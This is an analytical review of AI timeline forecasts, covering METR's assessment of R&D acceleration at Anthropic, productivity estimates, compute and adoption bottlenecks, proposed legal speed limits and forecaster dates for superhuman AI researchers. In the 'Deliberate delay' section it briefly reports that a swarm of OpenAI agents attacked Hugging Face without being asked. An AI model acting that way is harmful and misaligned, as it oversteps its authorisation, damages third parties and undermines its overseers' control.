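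The second stage is about research taste. Better taste can compensate for a shortage of chips because it lets a researcher learn more from the same number of experiments. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

In the third stage, better taste improves the software, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Progress keeps accelerating through taste alone if each doubling of effective compute brings more doublings of taste than are needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the same condition as in the growth equation, with taste in place of labour. Eli Lifland's settings for the model gave a 38% chance of meeting it. Many of the simulated futures that failed the condition still reached superintelligence quickly, and half of all simulated futures reached it within five years of automated coding. Lifland expected the transition to take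 two years and Daniel Kokotajlo a year and a half, both faster than the model predicted.

Forecast dates depend heavily on a few numbers that nobody can observe directly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to the one that controls whether time horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can complete, grow faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper favors forecasting from uplift, how many times more productive people are with AI than without it, arguing that researchers can estimate it more precisely. Its simpler model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't predict what happens after AI surpasses the best human researchers.

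In December, the AI Futures Project forecast that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than its earlier model had predicted, in significant part because it now assumed that AI would speed up AI development less before then. Within a year, METR had evidence on the size of that speed-up.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and measures of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews. METR is funded by donations and took no payment,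 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025 the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

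The estimate depends on which models it includes. METR included internal models the public has never seen, three of which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 because it left out the newest models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

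A point on the index may not mean the same thing at the top as lower down, so Gregory Lewis's objection to such scales applies fully to a ratio of two growth rates. The index also covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, but METR saw signs that these independent contributions would soon matter more. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and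 development in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude carried a task from start to finish under human supervision, so the figure is consistent with what staff told METR.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. Its view changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result.

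Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

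Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed to some extent. Because METR drew on evidence that readers can't see, its judgement deserves some weight beyond the published numbers, but the 80% should not be treated as a measurement.

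Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public statements were somewhat cautious. In an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

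### How much faster the researchers work

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than a doubling. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Staff gave these estimates by emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR called them very weak evidence.

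People misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found in a 2025 trial whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had raised it by 19%. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people may well still misjudge the effect. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, it also criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions.

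Even an accurate report of time saved may overstate how much AI adds to the value of a researcher's work. AI may let her finish a task in a twelfth of the time, but it may be a task she would never have thought worth doing without AI. METR's (2026) survey therefore asked about speed and value separately. Code output has the same weakness as a measure of productivity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed, and that the company acknowledged this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

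Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure called serial labour acceleration. A company's AI provides fourfold serial labour acceleration if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI but employees who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provided this much in spring 2026. He guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55.

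Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses the same idea against the high figures. He first endorsed METR's findings and showed that a sevenfold acceleration would be enough to explain overall progress speeding up by a factor of about 1.6. He then calculated that a sevenfold acceleration would also imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubts that the researchers would agree.

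These numbers come from Greenblatt's formula, in which seven times the labour multiplies software progress by 7 to the power 0.55, or about 2.9. The company would have to lose 91% of its computing power, with no change in labour, to slow progress by the same factor. The 98% figure assumes that people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, so that making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 7² = 49 times as many people.

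OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, losing 30% of computing power corresponds to a speedup by a factor of 1.34, and losing 40% of headcount to a factor of 1.29. Tadepalli rounds both to 1.3 and calculates that this speedup would raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. The overall effect is smaller because some progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect.

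| Source of the estimate | What it describes | Times as productive or fast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Measured speed of experienced programmers | 0.84 |
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | Serial labour acceleration at Anthropic | 1.55 |
| OpenAI's survey, converted by Tadepalli | Best current AI compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's survey of 130 staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of own output with Mythos Preview | 4 |
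| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code per developer | 8 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Average estimate of own productivity | 12 |

The figures of 1.3 and 12 conflict less than they seem to, because they have different starting points. OpenAI's researchers compared today's AI with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, while Anthropic's staff compared it with having no AI. OpenAI's question is closer to the right one for explaining why progress has sped up since October 2025, because the explanation depends on how much more AI helps now than it did then. People also had to name a price to answer it, which probably made them think harder than an emoji poll would. But OpenAI's answers are still hypothetical, and its models and habits may differ from Anthropic's.

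### Computing power as a rival explanation

If AI helps as little as Tadepalli thinks, something else must account for the speed-up at Anthropic, and he points to computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute, but the final training run is only one use of a company's chips. Before that run, according to Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, companies use computing power for trial runs at various scales, for generating artificial data and for models they never release. Tadepalli notes that METR did not rule out growth in this kind of computing as a cause. If Anthropic had twice as much of it as the earlier trend would predict, overall progress under Greenblatt's model would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in how much AI helps.

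He thinks it very likely that Anthropic did expand its computing power, because more productive researchers can each use more of it, so a sensible company buys more. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% instead of 80%. Under the formula, if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth in software progress, counted in doublings. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which makes his estimate plausible.

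The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also explain the speed-up by its inputs, crediting AI only with whatever the extra people and chips don't account for. Anthropic had the money to add both, since Todd found that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year. But steady growth in inputs, however fast, only keeps progress on its old trend, so inputs must have risen above their own trend to explain an acceleration. If headcount and computing power were both twice what was expected, Greenblatt's formula, with the same discount for duplicated effort, gives software progress about 1.65 times as fast without any help from AI. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and much of its computing data and still attributed most of the change to AI, which counts against the view that inputs explain all of it. Outsiders can't test a more moderate version, in which AI played some role, because the figures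 aren't public.

Tadepalli's own numbers don't fully account for METR's finding either. An AI effect of 1.12 and a computing effect of 1.24 multiply to about 1.4, which happens to match METR's estimate when it included other companies' models but is well short of 1.9. The total would reach 1.9 only if AI helps Anthropic more than the OpenAI survey suggests, or if the computing power for experiments more than doubled relative to its trend. Tadepalli partly accepts the first explanation, since he expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than 1.3.

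AI may also deserve some credit for the extra chips. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made it worthwhile to give its researchers more, so it would have bought less without useful AI. Counting those chips, 80% could be a fair estimate of AI's total contribution, even if less than half is a fair estimate of its labour's direct contribution.

The difference still matters for a forecast because a company can copy AI researchers as fast as it can run them, but it has to wait for chips. If much of the recent speed-up came from chips, each further speed-up requires another large purchase of them, and AI can accelerate its own development only as fast as new computing capacity can be built. Tadepalli concludes that governments that want to slow AI should restrict computing power for research. METR found that experiments face no obvious shortage of computing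 power for 12 months, which suggests that this limit is not close, though it is one of the findings METR trusted least.

### The other companies

Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent history is evidence against AI's help being decisive. If it were decisive, the company with the best internal AI should pull away from its rivals. Many people, himself included, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leaders because they assumed stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then DeepMind's Gemini 4 models Carbon and Neon scored very well on benchmarks. He asks how DeepMind could have caught up if its internal AI was worse.

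The company that seems to have caught up might simply have had more chips, or copied ideas that others had found first. It may also still be behind. The public sees only released models, and Anthropic had three unreleased ones in training within four months. Tadepalli grants that a gap in internal models probably remains, but argues that a compounding lead should also show up in released models, where the gap has narrowed since spring. That is a fair argument against the idea that one company is already pulling far ahead of the rest, but a weaker one against the idea that AI is speeding up all of them.

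The data from OpenAI and Google cover what AI can do in research. Unlike Anthropic, neither company has let METR measure how fast its models are improving. Tadepalli thinks Google's results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at about half of research tasks that take two to four hours. An AI with that failure rate can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can quickly tell which tasks it failed, so such figures are consistent with anything from a small speed-up to a doubling. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, which implies that it doesn't have one yet.

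Critics outside the laboratories often report that AI has changed little in their own work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers one such reader. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he largely agrees with the reader about today's AI. He has argued for a year and a half that current models are much less useful because they can't learn on the job. This weakens the claim that AI can already replace office workers, but not the claim that it speeds up AI research, where a program can grade much of the work. Tadepalli makes the converse point that METR's study concerns only the automation of AI research, so it is no evidence about how soon an automated researcher would lead to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

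### What the speed-up would do to the dates

Suppose, for illustration, that a SAR was four years away in December 2026 at the pace of progress before October 2025. At 1.1 times that pace, roughly what Tadepalli gets from the OpenAI survey, it would arrive in mid-2030. At 1.4 times, it would arrive in autumn 2029, and at METR's central estimate of twice the pace, in December 2028. So whether the SAR misses both deadlines, meets only the lenient one or just meets the strict one depends on the disputed speedup.

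All three dates assume that the pace stays constant. If it starts at double and doubles again every year, the same four years of progress take about 15 months, which moves the date to early 2028. METR's study cannot distinguish a single jump from the start of such a series, because it estimated one average rate for the year after October 2025. Mowshowitz points out that forecasters have already been too cautious once, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But going from a twofold to a fourfold pace is harder than going from normal to double. By Greenblatt's formula, if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, a fourfold pace of software progress takes about 12 times the original labour, which is what Anthropic's staff say they already have.

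## Why automated research might not transform the economy quickly

If a company built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, it would have automated one profession, and an unusual one, since AI researchers do almost all their work on computers and can often check a result by running a program. For the economy to change, AI would also have to master other professions, and companies would have to hand work over to it. Total output would have to rise even though some tasks stayed slow, and somebody would have to build the chips, power plants and robots. Governments or the AI companies might also choose to go slower. People who expect a long wait usually have one or two of these obstacles in mind, and some of them would delay economic change without delaying the technology.

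### From AI research to other professions

The AI Futures Project expects the step from a SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to take months. Lifland and colleagues, who think a SAR is likely in 2027, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, but agrees that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI and that TED-AI would soon follow.

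The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings it closer. Tadepalli objects that this assumes what the sceptics dispute. Many people with long timelines think progress depends mainly on something outside the laboratory, such as how fast a company can collect data on other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds this plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

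A company that wants to teach its model to code can set millions of problems and have a program mark the answers within seconds. To teach it to negotiate mergers, the company would need records of real negotiations, most of which are confidential, and some way to tell which ones went well. The parties themselves may not know that for five years, and even a brilliant researcher can't shorten that wait.

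Today's models are better at software tasks that are easy to check than at work that requires judgement. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. In November, no model met METR's standard for judgement work.

But people trained those models, and a SAR might train its successors differently. A lawyer learns to negotiate from a few dozen deals, so learning from little data is possible, and finding an algorithm that does it is an AI research problem. A SAR could work on it in a field with plenty of data, by training a model on a small part of the data and testing it on the rest. Nobody would know whether the method carried over to mergers until someone tried it there. That could easily take longer than the few months Lifland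 and colleagues allow. A delay of decades is harder to defend, because AI better than every human researcher would have to spend decades failing to reproduce something human brains already do.

### Learning on the job

A related obstacle is that models don't learn from experience the way employees do. A new hire is often not much use for the first few months, but she remembers her mistakes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a model has permanent knowledge, fixed during training, and a temporary memory that holds hundreds of pages. Nothing passes from the temporary memory to the permanent one, so when a conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out.

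Dwarkesh Patel made the lack of continual learning the best-known argument for longer timelines. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that the laboratories pay a whole supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be a waste if a humanlike learner were close, because such an AI could learn Excel on the job. The spending is decent evidence about what the laboratories expected over the next year or so, but weaker evidence about 2029, since a practice environment can recoup its cost in months.

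Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, held a similar view. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away, partly because models couldn't be relied on to remember what people told them. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that new coding agents had shaken him by December, when he wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". In notes he posted in January 2026, he said he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He also warned that the agents made subtle conceptual errors, as a hasty junior programmer might. The notes were about programming, and he did not revise his AGI estimate in them.

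Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

In his November reply to critics, Patel still calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But he no longer thinks human researchers must solve continual learning before AI can transform much. He now thinks AI can automate research without it, and that automated research will compress so much progress into a single year that the remaining gaps will close soon afterwards.

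His argument therefore depends on AI research itself needing little on-the-job learning. That seems right for running experiments but less so for choosing them, because a good researcher's taste comes largely from years of watching ideas fail.

Two people at Anthropic were more hopeful. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As of December 2026, Patel can still plausibly call continual learning the main thing models lack, so Douglas was probably too optimistic, though that depends on what counts as "satisfying".

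### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even a TED-AI would change little until people used it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case that adoption will take a long time. Their 2025 essay still treats AI as important. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet.

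Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Benchmarks measure only the methods. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide adoption into early adoption and adaptation. Large language models, for example, are a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In adaptation, the last stage, people change how they do things to suit the technology.

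A hospital might get access to an excellent diagnostic model on the day of its release, but it would still need a clinical trial, a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover mistakes, and doctors who had reorganized their work around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields like this, where errors can do serious harm, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

Narayanan's favourite illustration of slow adoption is ChatGPT. O'Reilly quotes him on figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released in August 2025. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used the more capable reasoning models on a given day. Altman's post also said that those shares rose to 7% and 24% within days of GPT-5's launch, because the new system chose automatically when to reason. Much of the lag therefore came from making users select a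 reasoning model from a menu that most never opened, and OpenAI removed that step overnight. Changing a hospital is harder, but the example supports Narayanan's critics at least as much as it supports him.

The figures for late 2026 are kinder to him:

- The share of American businesses that use AI, a quarter overall, is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune.
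- In the third quarter, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily, as Gallup reported in "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026).
- McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, little changed from 39% in its 2025 survey.

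The McKinsey figure is the most informative because the share of companies with a gain did not grow while the models got much better. But the figure counts tiny and enormous gains equally, so it could fail to reflect large effects at companies already in the 37%.

Patel explains numbers like these differently. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that large companies hold back because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy. If he is right, adoption should jump once AI can learn a job, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that it should stay slow even then.

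Current figures fit both explanations. Computing firms' lead slightly favours Patel's explanation, since AI is best at coding, but those firms also have the fewest regulators and the most staff who enjoy trying new software. Todd found that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which shows that some customers can adopt a product very fast when it works. New companies could also build around AI from the start and win business from slower ones, which in most industries takes years but not decades.

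Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended the thesis, sometimes against their own supporters. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis was never about how good any one model is, so neither weak releases nor strong ones, including this autumn's proofs, count for or against it.

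They also wrote that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said he was not worried about it. But he now describes the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Lifland and colleagues predict exactly such a discontinuity, so anyone who cites the framework against them has to show separately that none is coming. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mostly because people would like it to be true, which may well be so but has no bearing on how fast institutions such as hospitals change.

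### The tasks that stay slow

Economists also point out that even if every company adopted AI tomorrow, the tasks AI can't do would limit output. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, 80 do tasks that AI makes nearly free, 20 do tasks that AI can't do, and every product needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions, as a house needs both a design and a roof.

If the eighty stay at home, output doesn't rise, because the other twenty can put on only as many roofs as before. If all eighty retrain and join them, a hundred people do the slow tasks instead of twenty, and output rises fivefold. It can't rise further, however cheap designs become. The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy as to a research project that has to wait for its experiments.

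Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can often use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. A very careful design might need less roofing. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and a is the share of tasks that become free, the largest possible rise in output is

(1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − σ))

for any σ below one. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. At σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling.

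| Share of tasks that become nearly free | Largest rise with fixed proportions | Largest rise with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

All these figures assume that everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which would take years of retraining. They also depend heavily on the last few tasks, since going from 80% to 95% automation raises the ceiling more than going from zero to 80%.

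The argument about slow tasks concerns how far output can rise, but people often use it as if it were about how fast. A fivefold rise over ten years would mean growth of 17% a year, which no large economy has sustained for a decade. Most people would call that transformative. Slow tasks would rule out a transformation only if there were many of them or if people were very slow to move into them.

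Growth models differ mainly in how many tasks they assume AI will take over and when. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut costs by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but its inputs come from studies of 2023 chatbots and are obsolete now that agents can work for a week at a time.

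Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a more durable case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, AI automates the production of ideas as well as goods, so growth can feed on itself. With parameters based on the history of American automation, growth accelerates, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links", the tasks that people still do and that improve slowly.

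Ege Erdil, who also builds growth models, reaches very different conclusions. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), he and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They thought it plausible that AI able to broadly replace human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but did not think high confidence was warranted. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's current median for full automation as 2040, the year in which Jones and Tonetti expect output to be 4% above trend. Erdil therefore thinks it about as likely as not that AI will be able to do everything by then, which would leave no weak links and so remove the ceiling.

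Much of the gap arises because Jones and Tonetti use past automation as a guide. Earlier machines took over one kind of task at a time, and engineers had to design each machine. A TED-AI would take over nearly all mental tasks at once, which has no precedent in their data. Physical tasks would remain, though, and the historical pace may be a better guide for those.

### Chips, electricity and robots

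Erdil's forecast for physical work is useful because he takes fast progress seriously. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be impressive, but these tasks are much simpler than rewiring a house.

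Building the robots would also take time. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* reports that 542,000 industrial robots were installed worldwide in 2024, most of them arms bolted to a factory floor. If production stayed at that level through 2026 and then doubled every year, factories would build about 7.6 million robots from 2027 through 2029, or roughly one for every 470 workers worldwide. The total would pass a billion in 2036.

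Doubling every year is very fast for a physical industry. American aircraft production grew that fast during World War II, from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, with the government paying and car makers converting their plants. AI might do better by designing simpler robots and running the factories around the clock. It could also do without robots for a while by using a camera and an earpiece to guide unskilled workers through skilled jobs. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, so it is hard to say how much it would help.

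Chips and electricity matter earlier, because companies need them to develop AI as well as to use it. The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back in December 2025, using a new model that took account of power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply (Isshiki, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 2026, an article for a Japanese trade magazine). The earlier model relied much more on software improving itself.

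The supply of chips for the next three years is largely settled. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A factory started today and built at that pace would open in mid-2030, after the two-to-three-year window has closed. Almost every chip that companies use before then will come from a factory that already exists or is under construction.

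Electricity is more of a constraint in particular places than worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use a little under 3% in 2030. The world can generate that much, but a company that wants a gigawatt in one place within a year may still have to wait for a grid connection.

People who doubt that computing power will limit automated research usually point out that more efficient software lets the same chips do more work. This allows a company to serve more customers without buying more chips, but it helps research less, because frontier experiments need a lot of computing power however efficient the code is.

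### Deliberate delay

People could also slow AI down on purpose, and in September 2026 the heads of the leading companies began asking for this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

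A delay of a year or two is about as long as the whole window. If a SAR would otherwise arrive in December 2027, a one-year delay would push it to the strict deadline of December 2028, and a two-year delay would push it to the lenient deadline of December 2029.

The steps Anthropic has taken are much smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, it also won't use that model to help build later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legal speed limits, and he has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a pause as infeasible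 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, so the waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, extending the months that Lifland and colleagues expect between a SAR and TED-AI to a year or two. The real delay would be shorter in every case, because the researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited.

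Congress could impose more restrictions on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources used to build frontier models, and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, the agency could ban fully automated AI research.

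Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in June 2027, the limits would start in December 2028, a year or more after Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, so the government could act sooner if it decided that it faced an emergency.

Other proposals go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Their definition includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance, so the ban would also cover TED-AI.

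The politics of AI have moved quickly. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush a law. In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that the MONITOR Act would largely write the administration's existing practice into law. None of the three bills has passed, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

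A serious slowdown is most likely if AI keeps accelerating, because another incident or a visible leap in ability would frighten people. Governments are therefore most likely to step in when a SAR could otherwise arrive earliest. A forecast that assumes no slowdown will give too early a date if it is read as a prediction of when a SAR will actually arrive.

### What each obstacle delays

| Obstacle | Delays a SAR | Delays TED-AI | Delays economic transformation |
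|---|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to score or short of data | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| No learning on the job | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Slow adoption | Only through lost revenue | Only through lost revenue | Yes |
| Tasks that stay slow across the economy | No | No | Yes |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robots and factories | No | No | Yes |
| Deliberate slowdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

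Slow adoption can indirectly delay capability, because AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors. Apart from that, the adoption figures, the weak links and the shortage of robots are no reason to doubt that a laboratory will have a TED-AI by December 2028. Reasons to doubt it have to come from hard-to-score work, on-the-job learning, chips or politics. Of these, only chips and politics would also substantially delay a SAR.

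Transformation within the window is much less likely. If TED-AI arrived in December 2028, companies would have one year before the lenient deadline to reorganise, retrain staff and build machines for the physical work. Even on optimistic assumptions about robots, that is too little time to change an economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The main exception is Karnofsky's third route, in which AI-based weapons or surveillance change the world directly. A government could use these without waiting for customers or automating the last 20% of each job.

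## What forecasters predict and how well they have done

Most forecasters try to predict when the technology will arrive, not when the economic change that may follow it will happen. Their dates for a SAR, or for something close to a TED-AI, range from early 2027 to after 2050. They used different definitions and answered at different times, and AI advanced so fast in 2026 that a forecast from May is already out of date.

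### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project's dates are among the earliest. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their November forecast, a SAR in 2027. If AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, a SAR arrives in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 once they discard the simulated futures that don't match METR's findings at Anthropic. The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's study or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those sources would shift the results together.

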